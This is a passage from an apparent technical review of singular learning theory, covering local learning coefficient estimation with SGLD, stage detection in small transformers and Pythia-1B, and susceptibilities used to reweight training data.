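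A deeper problem is that nobody has proved that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network's posterior. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the existing proofs require the slope of the landscape to grow no faster than the distance from the centre, as it does in a bowl. In a degenerate landscape it can grow much faster. With a loss of *u*²*v*², doubling both weights makes the slope eight times as steep. An unlucky step can move the weights to a point so steep that the next step overshoots to an even higher point on the other side. For a simpler version of SGLD that uses all the data at every step, mathematicians have proved that the sampler diverges in such landscapes. In practice, the spring and small steps often keep the sampler stable long enough to get an estimate, but there is no theorem that explains why.

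### Checks against known answers

Without a proof, researchers test the estimator on networks whose LLC they know. The best available test cases are deep linear networks, for which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient in 2024. These networks multiply their input by one matrix of weights after another. A single matrix could compute anything such a network can, but the network's loss landscape is highly degenerate.

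Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula on hundreds of random networks, ranging from about a thousand to 100 million weights, and found close agreement at all sizes. They also found that, on a small nonlinear network, SGLD gave nearly the same estimates as a slower method that uses all the data and corrects its own numerical errors.

The comparison with Aoyagi's formula was flawed because the formula gives the lowest LLC among all of a network's perfect solutions, while the team had tested randomly chosen ones, whose true LLC could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this with a benchmark that uses newer mathematics to calculate the exact LLC of each solution tested. They tested the most degenerate solutions in networks with up to 100 million weights. They tested more typical solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating their exact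 LLC is too slow in larger ones.

All five samplers tested could estimate the LLC correctly on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which gives each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions more reliably. When its step size was too large, it failed obviously, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses preconditioned SGLD to estimate the LLC of transformers.

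Hitchcock and Hoogland also found that the errors depend on the solution being measured. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at typical ones. The preconditioned version overestimated it at typical solutions. If a network becomes less degenerate during training, part of the measured change in its LLC could therefore come from a change in the sampler's error.

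Deep linear networks also lack some of the degeneracy possible in other models. Their LLC is always half the number of directions that the data constrain, so they have no landscapes like *u*²*v*⁴. Furman and Lau acknowledge that good results on these networks don't establish accuracy on nonlinear ones, and that checking accuracy there would take substantial new mathematics. Researchers can test whether the estimates for a language model are stable and consistent, but they don't have a known correct value for comparison.

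### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

Even with a perfect estimate of the LLC, SLT would not fully describe actual training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. SGD follows a single path from a random start, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the solution it reaches need not be among the most probable ones.

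This is a bigger problem for predicting the outcome of training than for measuring the solution it reaches. The estimator can measure the loss landscape around a solution regardless of how the weights got there. But the free energy formula predicts which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer, while a developer wants to know which one SGD will find.

There are theoretical reasons to expect some resemblance. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studied an idealisation of SGLD with very small steps, in which a point moves randomly among the solutions with zero loss. In the *u*²*v*² landscape, a point on one arm of the cross is also pushed sideways by noise. It has more room to move sideways near the centre, where the walls are less steep, so the random motion draws it inward. The pull doubles each time the distance to the centre halves, and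 once the point reaches the centre it stays there. Larsson's analysis suggests that in more complicated landscapes the point moves through a series of increasingly degenerate solutions.

This would help explain why training finds degenerate solutions even though it does no Bayesian calculation. But Larsson assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, while the noise in SGD depends on the data and the direction. The analysis also excludes networks whose activation functions have sharp corners, such as ReLU, and Larsson has not proved that the real motion converges to the idealised motion as the steps shrink.

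*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) compares SGD with a Bayesian posterior more directly. It models the later part of training as a fluid seeping through porous rock. SGD can get held up for a long time in regions with a low LLC, which have a lot of room. The theory predicts that SGD ends up with a distorted version of the posterior, because some regions with high posterior probability are hard for it to reach. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this by training many copies of a small network on a simple artificial dataset and sorting the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured different clusters from the posterior, but the two distributions almost matched after they applied the theory's correction.

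The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose a scale in the correction by comparing the theory with the SGD results, and they approximated the posterior with SGLD, the same unproven sampler. Their formula for how far the weights drift late in training fitted larger networks well, including language models with up to 33 million weights, but this tests their description of how the weights move, not the match with the posterior. They also assume that training approaches a steady state, and say that their theory doesn't fully cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which developers commonly use to train language models.

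The move from pentagon to hexagon appeared in the posterior but not in SGD. A developer who used the free energy formula to predict when a model would switch solutions could therefore be wrong about the training run, even if the prediction was correct for a Bayesian learner.

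## Does the coefficient show when a model learns something, early and clearly enough to act on?

The free energy formula may not predict when SGD will switch solutions, but a developer could still estimate the LLC at each checkpoint and watch for the switch. This is worth the compute only if the LLC shows something the loss curve doesn't, or shows it sooner. Researchers have tracked the LLC through training in networks ranging from 18 weights to a billion, and the signal is much easier to read in the small ones.

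### Stages in small networks

The toy network that represents six features as arrows in two dimensions learns in steps. Its loss stays flat for a while, then drops suddenly as the arrows rearrange. Chen and colleagues started SGD close to a four-sided solution, so that each run would pass through several others, and estimated the LLC along the way. Whenever the loss dropped, the LLC estimate jumped. In 400 other runs, started from random points in the posterior, the flat stretches again matched solutions the team had already worked out, and the solutions with lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

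In this network, the LLC gives no advance warning, because its steps coincide with steps in the loss. Unlike the loss, it also shows that each new solution is more complex than the last.

Larger networks rarely have such clean steps. Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers. One was the 3-million-weight language model from the first section, which has two layers of attention heads (the parts that let a transformer look back at earlier tokens) and no other processing layers. The other, with about 50,000 weights, was trained to predict the output for a new input, given example inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule. The team estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes inside the model during each stage.

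| Model | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common three- and four-token sequences; use of position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads, which complete the induction circuit |
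| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Working out the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse results on unusually large inputs; many weights near the output fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse, spreading to earlier layers |
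| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing significant found |

The induction circuit is a group of heads that helps the model predict the next token by copying what followed the current token earlier in the text. If a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, whose name the model reads as "D", "urs" and "ley", the circuit helps it predict "urs" after the next "D".

The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random start. In three of the five language runs, the last stage split into smaller ones.

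The best evidence that the LLC can reveal changes that are hard to see in the loss curve comes from late in the regression run. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are plain in the loss curve, but between steps 126,000 and 320,000 the loss improved by only 0.05 while the LLC fell by 44. During that time the model kept getting slightly better at typical problems but worse at problems with unusually large inputs, and a developer watching the loss alone would have seen only the improvement.

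This example also calls for caution in reading the LLC, because the model that was simpler in SLT's sense was also more fragile. Hoogland and colleagues think the collapsing weights explain part of the fall in the LLC, since the output no longer depends on many of the weights that feed into them. They say there is still no full theoretical account of stages in which the LLC falls.

In the language model, the LLC came closest to giving an early warning at step 6,500, when it stopped rising and began to fall. Heads that look at the previous token were forming, but the model didn't start using the induction circuit to make better predictions until after step 8,500. In principle that gave about 2,000 steps of warning, but nobody could have recognised the turn at step 6,500. The fall was only 1.6, after a rise of 49, and the team found the boundary by fitting a smooth curve to the whole run, including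 later steps. The team also compared the heads' weights directly and found that the heads had begun to pass information to each other before step 6,500, and before any measurable change in the model's outputs.

The position of a boundary also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the curve is smoothed, whether time is on a linear or logarithmic scale, and how flat the curve must be to count as level. Once an analyst has made these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further judgment. An engineer using the method during a run would have to make them beforehand, without knowing what the curve would look like.

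Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as learning from context, to show up as separate stages in the LLC of a whole model. One remedy is the refined LLC introduced by Wang, Hoogland and others (2025), which can measure a single attention head by letting its weights vary while the rest of the network stays fixed. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) write in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that this version distinguishes heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms are already known. If it also worked in large models, it could show developers which parts of a model to examine and when.

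### A test against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights and 154 released checkpoints. They say their study is the first to check whether SLT's measurements agree with an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model.

The researchers chose a mechanism that matches brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". A computer program solves this by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so the researchers knew exactly what information a network would need. Pythia-1B learns the skill slowly and imperfectly. At the end of training, its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first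 86% of the time.

The team divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which process each token separately. By switching components off and seeing what went wrong, they found 26 that carry out the task in five stages, from reading the brackets to choosing an answer. To check this, they erased the part of the signal that represents the stack from the output of the components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed at around 60% when they erased random parts of the same size.

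They then compared the circuit with the loss landscape. Their main measurement was each component's *Fisher trace*, the sum of the Fisher information over all its weights. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in its weights, so a component has a high Fisher trace if small random changes to its weights would alter the predictions a lot. The team also switched off each component at each checkpoint and recorded how much the predictions changed. If the landscape's geometry shows learning, the two measurements should rise and fall together.

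The two measurements changed together to some extent. The researchers compared their changes from each checkpoint to the next, after controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, with a median of 0.51. A fresh set of bracket strings gave the same result in a subset of 33 components. The correlation between the measurements themselves, rather than their changes, was only 0.15.

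The 0.51 correlation mainly shows that the Fisher trace tracks change in the model as a whole. When the team replaced each component's own switch-off results with the median results for the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. Using a randomly chosen other component's results lowered it to 0.26, so the Fisher trace has some information about individual components, but not enough to identify reliably which one is learning.

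One reason is that a component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network. For 33 components, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from an earlier and a later checkpoint, to find out which weights caused the trace to change. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, the layers before it for 35%, and the layers after it for most of the rest. A rise in one head's trace may therefore come from learning elsewhere in the network.

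Measuring components separately can also hide the importance of a group. The eight heads in the first layer largely do the same job. At step 32,000, switching off all eight reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, from about 3.5. The effects of switching them off one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the heads' combined Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects on the predictions (0.71), but showed almost no correlation with the effect of removing the whole group (0.03).

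Ji and colleagues also estimated the LLC of every component at the final checkpoint, using a sampler that corrects its own numerical errors. On the bracket strings, the estimates ranked the components much as the effects of switching them off did, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets to test, compared with 5,493 in the bracket strings, and the team hadn't identified the circuit on natural text. The weak result might come partly from the small sample or from a different mechanism.

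The correlation also depends on the units. In the main experiment, the sampler changed each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights around it. When the team instead used changes of the same absolute size for all weights, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true LLC doesn't depend on the units, so something else must be affecting these estimates.

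### Does the LLC add anything to ordinary curvature?

For a landscape shaped like a bowl, possibly with some flat directions, Ji and colleagues give an exact formula for what the sampler should find:

estimate = ½ × the sum over all directions of *s*μ / (1 + *s*μ)

Here μ is the curvature in a given direction, and *s* depends on the sampler's settings, growing with the inverse temperature and with the square of the distance the spring lets the weights move. The formula is half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity the physicist David MacKay described in 1992.

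Suppose one component has a single direction with a curvature of 100, and another has 100 directions with a curvature of 1 each, so both have a total curvature of 100. If *s* is 0.001, the estimates are almost equal, at 0.045 and 0.050. If *s* is 100, they are 0.5 and 49.5. When *s* is small, the estimate is roughly proportional to the total curvature. It counts the directions that the data constrain, as the LLC is supposed to, only when *s* is large.

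The estimates for Pythia-1B at the final checkpoint ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. At these settings, a developer could skip the sampling and measure curvature directly.

The team also calculated the count that larger values of *s* would give, using the full range of curvatures for every component at every checkpoint. This count was more specific to each component than the Fisher trace. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own switch-off results and only 0.13 with the model-wide median. But it failed for the components that mattered most, the 26 in the bracket circuit, where the correlation was 0.09.

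For example, suppose training doubles the output strength of a component with a single weight. Switching it off then does four times as much damage, but the data still constrain only one direction, so the LLC stays at ½. Ji and colleagues conclude that the circuit's components gained influence mostly by growing stronger in directions that the data already constrained. A count of constrained directions may show when a component is being built, but it may not reflect the component's later growth in importance.

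The count also never levelled off as *s* increased. It grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in *s* between 10,000 and a million, and even faster beyond a million, so there was no natural value of *s* at which to take the count as the LLC.

SLT's most distinctive contribution concerns loss landscapes that aren't bowl-shaped, where the loss rises more slowly than curvature can describe. In Pythia-1B, the departure from a bowl shape made hardly any difference as long as the weights stayed close enough to preserve the model's predictions. At an *s* of 10,000, the correction for this departure was typically 0.03% of the estimate.

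The usual sampler doesn't stay that close. With standard SGLD settings, the weights typically moved three to seven times their own size from where they started, and every run changed the model's predictions substantially. Most of this movement was random noise. In 160 steps at the smaller step size, noise alone shifts each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001), or 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight in this model. Holding the weights in place would take a spring about 7,000 times stiffer than the standard one, and the loss would then hardly affect where the samples fall.

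Ji and colleagues saw how this can affect a whole-model curve in a separate set of SGLD runs with an even weaker spring. At the final checkpoint, sampling raised the model's loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 that random guessing among all 50,304 tokens would give. If sampling raises every checkpoint's loss to about the same level, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the checkpoint's original loss, and the LLC curve is the loss curve turned upside down. Over the 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the estimates and the upside-down loss was about 0.99. The explanation fits less well after step 2,000, when the loss was changing more slowly.

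Oddly, these far-ranging samples tracked a feature that the careful ones did not. The model gradually learns to represent the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket, and researchers can measure this by how well a simple formula recovers the distance from the model's internal state. The SGLD estimates for single components followed this feature's growth, with a correlation of 0.46 after the usual adjustments, while the Fisher trace did not. But for changes from one checkpoint to the next, the SGLD correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the broad trend without showing when the feature formed.

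Hoogland and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about the LLC in their regression model. They found that two common statistics, the total curvature and the largest curvatures, missed three of the four stage boundaries. Given the formula, both results could be right. A few very steep directions can dominate the total curvature, whereas no direction can add more than ½ to the LLC estimate. The LLC may therefore have done better because it summarised the curvature differently, not because it contained other information. This could be tested by calculating all the curvatures of the regression model and checking whether the formula reproduces its LLC curve.

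Ordinary curvature sometimes marks development too. Hoogland and colleagues cite an experiment by Angelica Chen and others in which a language model's Fisher information spiked just as its attention heads began to follow the grammar of sentences.

SLT is more useful where components back each other up. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is *a* + *b* − *ab*, with both weights at 1. If either weight changes alone, the output stays at 1, so each weight looks useless when measured separately. If both fall to zero, so does the output. Around the solution, the loss has the form *u*²*v*², where *u* and *v* are the changes in the two weights. This is the landscape of crossing lines from the previous section. At the crossing, the loss has no curvature in any direction, but its LLC is ½.

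Real components may share some of this structure. For pairs within the bracket circuit, the team measured how strongly the two components interact beyond what curvature can express. This interaction correlated weakly with the extra damage from switching off both components (about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for pairs outside the circuit). For a single component of Pythia-1B, the LLC estimate gives almost no information beyond curvature at sampler settings that keep the model working. It might give more for groups of components or for the whole model, but the standard sampler can't show this reliably if it breaks the model first.

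### Do large models have phase transitions at all?

Developmental interpretability needs both a good measurement and learning that happens in distinct transitions the measurement can find. The sceptics from the first section doubt that the term "phase transition" fits deep learning, and the smooth loss curves of large models seem to support them.

Murfet replied that such curves could hide many transitions. If thousands of small steps overlap, their sum looks smooth. This is plausible, but it makes the idea harder to refute, because a smooth loss curve no longer counts against it. To support it, researchers would need to separate the steps by measuring parts of the model or particular kinds of data.

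The results from Pythia-1B show how difficult that is. The Fisher traces of different components followed nearly the same course through training, with a median correlation of 0.91 between pairs. They fell by a factor of about nine, then rose again late in the run. The effects of switching the components off were much less alike, with a median correlation of 0.47. If the components did go through separate transitions, the Fisher trace would tend to blur them together. On the bracket task, the model's performance improved gradually, but its internal record of the distance to the last open bracket had mostly formed by step 2,000, just over 1% of the way through training.

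Physicists have found a more abrupt change in a closely related model without using SLT. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at how a model represents a document's tokens at each layer. They measured how far the document's average representation is from those of other documents, relative to how much its own tokens' representations vary. They also measured the number of directions in which those token representations vary.

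The two numbers give each layer a position on a map, so a document traces a path as the model processes it. In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered the same small region and stayed there. In 156 networks with random weights, most paths drifted towards one of two extremes, where either the tokens of a document became nearly identical or the documents became hard to tell apart.

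Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer positions inside the trained models' region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. In untrained networks, each layer tends to continue the movement of the layer before it. This tendency is close to zero in trained models, and in Pythia-1.4B it suddenly fell to about zero during the same interval. The team interprets the two changes as a phase transition.

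Song and colleagues measured nothing between steps 256 and 512, so they can't tell whether the change was sudden or spread steadily over those 256 steps. Their map also gives a false reading at step 0, before any learning, because the deep layers happen to fall in the trained region. They needed the second measurement to distinguish these untrained layers from trained ones.

Some change does seem to occur around this time. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, the part of the landscape that curvature doesn't capture was largest, relative to curvature, between steps 128 and 512. Both measurements may reflect the same early reorganisation, although the models differ in size and nobody has compared the measurements directly.

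The founders of developmental interpretability hoped to study a series of transitions, but the phase diagram shows only one, in the first 0.5% of training. That transition is when the network starts to process text like a trained model. A developer worried about a dangerous capability would want to know when the network later learns particular skills, which the diagram doesn't show.

### What an engineer could do with the signal

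An engineer would want the signal to come before the change in behaviour, but current evidence can't show that it does. Ji and colleagues compared changes in the Fisher trace with changes in the components' effects over the same intervals, which were 1,000 steps long for most of training, so their analysis would not reveal whether one came first. To find out, researchers would have to save checkpoints more often around a known event and test whether earlier readings predict later behaviour.

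To act on the coefficient during training, developers would have to predict a change without seeing the rest of the run, which is harder than finding boundaries in a finished curve. Hoogland, Ji, Song and their respective colleagues all analysed saved checkpoints, and none of them used a reading to alter training. A detector that runs during training needs a rule for raising an alarm, and its designers would have to measure how often the rule misses a change or reacts to noise.

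Computing time is another obstacle. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 200 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to estimate the LLC at all the checkpoints of their 3-million-weight language model. For repeat runs, they used fewer sampling chains and needed about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's specialised AI processor. The phase-diagram method is much simpler to run because it only passes 96 documents through the model once, but it detects a less specific kind of change.

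For any skill that developers can name in advance, an ordinary test usually takes less compute and is easier to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC has the advantage that it can detect a change without anyone knowing what to look for. This matters for safety because the most worrying capability may be one that nobody thought to test. But this advantage applies best to the LLC of a whole model on general text, where small changes are hardest to see. Ji and colleagues got their more detailed results by measuring components on bracket strings, which required them to choose brackets in advance.

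For now, the LLC could realistically be used to choose which checkpoints to examine more closely. If it moved while the loss stayed nearly flat, engineers could run more kinds of tests on the checkpoints from that period. In the regression model, this would have led them to checkpoints where tests with large inputs would have revealed the growing fragility. A false alarm would lead only to some extra testing, so the signal wouldn't need to be as reliable as one used to stop the run.

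## How do susceptibilities turn a measurement of a network into a choice of training data?

A developer can use the LLC to detect that a model has changed, but not to decide what to do about it. One option is to change the training data by adding examples, leaving some out, or giving some more weight in the loss. A susceptibility is the rate at which some property of a model would change if the training data shifted slightly towards a given example. With enough susceptibilities, a developer can work backwards from a desired change in the model to a change in the data.

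### From a derivative to a covariance

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of susceptibility from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak external field. Here the network replaces the material, and a shift in the training data replaces the field.

The definition starts with an observable φ, which can be any function of the weights. In the experiments of *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), it is always the loss on some dataset. The posterior covers many settings of the weights, so φ has an average over the posterior, written ⟨φ⟩. Now replace a small fraction *h* of the training data with other data. The posterior moves, and the average moves with it. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this change when *h* is close to zero:

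χ = (1/*n*β) × d⟨φ⟩/d*h*, at *h* = 0

As in the LLC estimator, *n* is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature. Dividing by *n*β only simplifies the result.

Measuring this directly would mean sampling a new posterior for every change to the data that a developer might consider. Baker and colleagues avoid that with a standard argument from statistical physics. The posterior weights each setting *w* by exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*)), where *L* is the loss on the original data. Let Δ*L* be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. After the shift, the loss is *L* + *h*Δ*L*, so the weight of each setting is multiplied by exp(−*n*β*h*Δ*L*). For small *h*, this is about 1 − *n*β*h*Δ*L*, and the new average is

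⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ (⟨φ⟩ − *n*β*h*⟨φΔ*L*⟩) / (1 − *n*β*h*⟨Δ*L*⟩)

The denominator keeps the probabilities adding up to one. If we keep only the terms proportional to *h*, the average has changed by −*n*β*h*(⟨φΔ*L*⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨Δ*L*⟩). The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and Δ*L*, which is positive when they tend to be high together. Dividing by *n*β*h* gives

χ = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*)

For example, suppose the sampler returns only two settings of the weights, A and B, with equal probability. The observable is the loss on a programming test, which is 2.0 for A and 2.4 for B. On one training example, A's loss is 0.5 above its average training loss, and B's is 1.0 above. The covariance of the two measurements is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, so χ is −0.05. Baker and colleagues set *n*β to 30. With that value, shifting 1% of the data to this example should change the average test loss by 30 × 0.01 × −0.05, or −0.015.

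We can check this directly. The shift multiplies A's weight by 0.861 and B's by 0.741, so A's share of the probability rises from 50% to 53.7%, and the average test loss falls from 2.2 to 2.185. The average improves because A does better than B on both the example and the test.

Researchers can estimate the covariance using only samples from the original posterior. They run SGLD once, record the observable and the loss on each training example at every sample, and calculate a susceptibility for each example without retraining the network. The susceptibility for a dataset is the average over its examples, so researchers can use the same values to predict the response to any mixture of them. They arrange the results in a response matrix, with a row for each observable and a column for each example. The calculation is closely related to influence functions, an older way to estimate how a training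 example affects a model's predictions.

The formula is exact for the posterior, but the estimates depend on the same unproven sampler as the LLC. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also notes that a susceptibility is an average over samples, so there are no repeated training runs to show whether the response is reproducible. Researchers have to change the data and train again to find out.

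### What the matrix reveals about a network

Baker and colleagues first used susceptibilities for interpretability, on the 3-million-weight language model from the previous section. They gave each of its 16 attention heads an observable, which is the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. The average of this observable is closely related to the head's refined LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the data shift. Each token in a text has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. After subtracting each head's average, the team reads a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it hinders the prediction.

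To find patterns in these numbers, they used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of heads that accounts for the most variation between tokens, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component mainly separated tokens that start words from tokens that end them. The second separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs. A third component was related to closing brackets, though less clearly.

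The induction result checked the method against a circuit the team already knew. The second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so someone who didn't know about the circuit might have ignored it. But the runs agreed with each other, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The susceptibilities also had very little correlation with the effects of switching heads off, so they don't just duplicate the results of that simpler test.

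In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same 16 numbers through training. They treated each token as a point with 16 coordinates and flattened the cloud of points into a picture. Different kinds of token were mixed together at step 900 but had separated into bands by step 17,500. Among tokens that complete a repeated pair, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming.

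The picture also contained a "spacing fin", a structure nobody had noticed before, made up of spaces that follow a long run of other spaces. They were arranged by the length of the run, which suggests that the model had learned to count the spaces. Wang and colleagues don't yet know how it does this, and they think the way the text was split into tokens may have made the fin more prominent.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They took 780,000 tokens in context and grouped those with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters. Many clusters reflect a token's role more than its spelling. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

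About half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the 14-million-weight model. The clusters also remained coherent when the team recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. A larger model should respond to more patterns, so the method probably misses some. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because larger models are harder to sample from and the distances between their susceptibilities are noisier.

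### Working backwards to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the response matrix in reverse. Let d*h* be a list of changes to the weights of the training examples, and d*μ* the resulting changes in the averages of the observables. If the changes are small, then, leaving out the factor *n*β,

d*μ* = χ d*h*

A developer who knows d*h* can use this to predict d*μ*. In patterning, the developer chooses d*μ* and solves for d*h*. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different reweightings would work. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squares:

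d*h* = χ†d*μ*

The symbol χ† stands for the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a standard way to solve equations of this kind.

For example, suppose the observables are a model's arithmetic accuracy and grammar accuracy, and the training data fall into three groups. The arithmetic row of the matrix is (1, −1, 0). Extra weight on group 1 raises arithmetic accuracy, extra weight on group 2 lowers it by the same amount, and extra weight on group 3 does not change it. The grammar row is (1, 1, −2). The developer wants to raise arithmetic accuracy by one unit without changing grammar accuracy, so the target is (1, 0).

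Adding one unit of weight to group 1 would produce the gain in arithmetic but also raise grammar by one unit. The pseudo-inverse gives (½, −½, 0), which means half a unit more weight on group 1 and half a unit less on group 2. Arithmetic then rises by ½ + ½ = 1, and grammar changes by ½ − ½ = 0. Adding equal weight to all three groups would change neither, because each row sums to zero, so the smallest solution leaves the total weight unchanged.

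The answer is less reliable when two observables respond to the data in almost the same way. If the grammar row were (1, −0.9, −0.1), the same target would require changes of about −2.7, −3.7 and +6.3. The linear formula can't be trusted for changes this large, and a small error in the matrix would change them a lot. In their later work on a reward model, Wang and colleagues warn that even when the estimated matrix converges to the true one, its pseudo-inverse may not. A mathematical fix limits the size of the weights, but they did not test it. Some targets are also impossible to reach by reweighting the available data.

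The equation also describes the posterior around a trained network, but the developer then trains a new network from random weights. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this step assumes SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner. They tested the approach in two experiments.

### Speeding up or preventing the induction circuit

The first experiment was an attempt to control when the induction circuit forms. Baker and colleagues had already linked the circuit to the second component of the response matrix, which made the inversion simple. According to the equation, changing the weights of tokens in proportion to their scores on a component strengthens or weakens that component. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence tend to have strongly negative scores on the second component. In a passage about an enzyme, for instance, the rare biological terms had these scores only from their second appearance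 onwards.

Wang and Murfet measured the scores on enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They then trained new models on repeated passes through this text for up to about 20,000 steps, well after the circuit normally forms. They multiplied the loss on tokens with scores below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, and between −2 and 0 the weight changed gradually from the multiplier to 1. They trained four models for each multiplier.

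| Weight on induction tokens | Induction circuit | Second component's share of variance | Loss on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost absent | 0.98% | Highest |
| 1 (unmodified) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two | 2.96% | Lowest |
| 2 | Formed earlier and more strongly | 2.88% | In between |
| 4 | Formed earlier and more strongly, often with three induction heads | 2.16% | In between |

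The variance and loss figures come from one model for each weighting, but the team measured the circuit in all 16 models, using a standard score for induction heads.

The circuit responded as predicted in both directions, but forming it earlier did not produce a better model. The unmodified run had the lowest loss on the original data, partly because it was the only one trained on exactly that loss. The extra weight might still help if a developer applied it only until the circuit formed and then returned to the normal data. Wang and Murfet suggest this kind of intervention but did not try it.

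This experiment is also an early sign of possible spillover, because the researchers made a model acquire a useful ability sooner.

It is less clear how much the susceptibilities contributed. A model is unlikely to learn the circuit if training does not reward it for predicting repeated sequences, and a simple program could find those sequences in the text. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with weights chosen by such a program. The intervention was not entirely precise either, because removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' susceptibilities to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

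In two simpler checks, Wang and Murfet edited the data without using the patterning equation. Replacing long runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the spacing fin. Replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets created a similar fin for brackets. These checks show that changing the data can remove or create structure that susceptibilities detect, but they don't test whether the equation finds the right changes.

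### Choosing between two rules that fit the data

The second experiment addresses a safety problem from the first section, that two networks can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Wang and Murfet give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler solution than "go to the cheese", so a Bayesian learner could prefer it even if it earned slightly less reward. Patterning might prevent this by changing the data to make the unwanted solution more complex.

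They tested the idea on small transformers that classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. Li and others had designed the training data so that two rules would fit it perfectly. A network could check that the brackets nest properly, as in "(())", or just that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", on which the two rules give different answers, and the researchers used these strings as a test. A network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that only counts brackets accepts them and scores close to 0.

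Both rules reach zero loss on the training data, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC, according to the free energy formula. Wang and Murfet therefore used the LLC of each solution as an observable. To favour nesting, the target is to lower the LLC of the nesting solution and raise that of the counting solution. If the two rows of the response matrix are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudo-inverse reduces to weighting each string by its susceptibility at the counting solution minus its susceptibility at the nesting solution.

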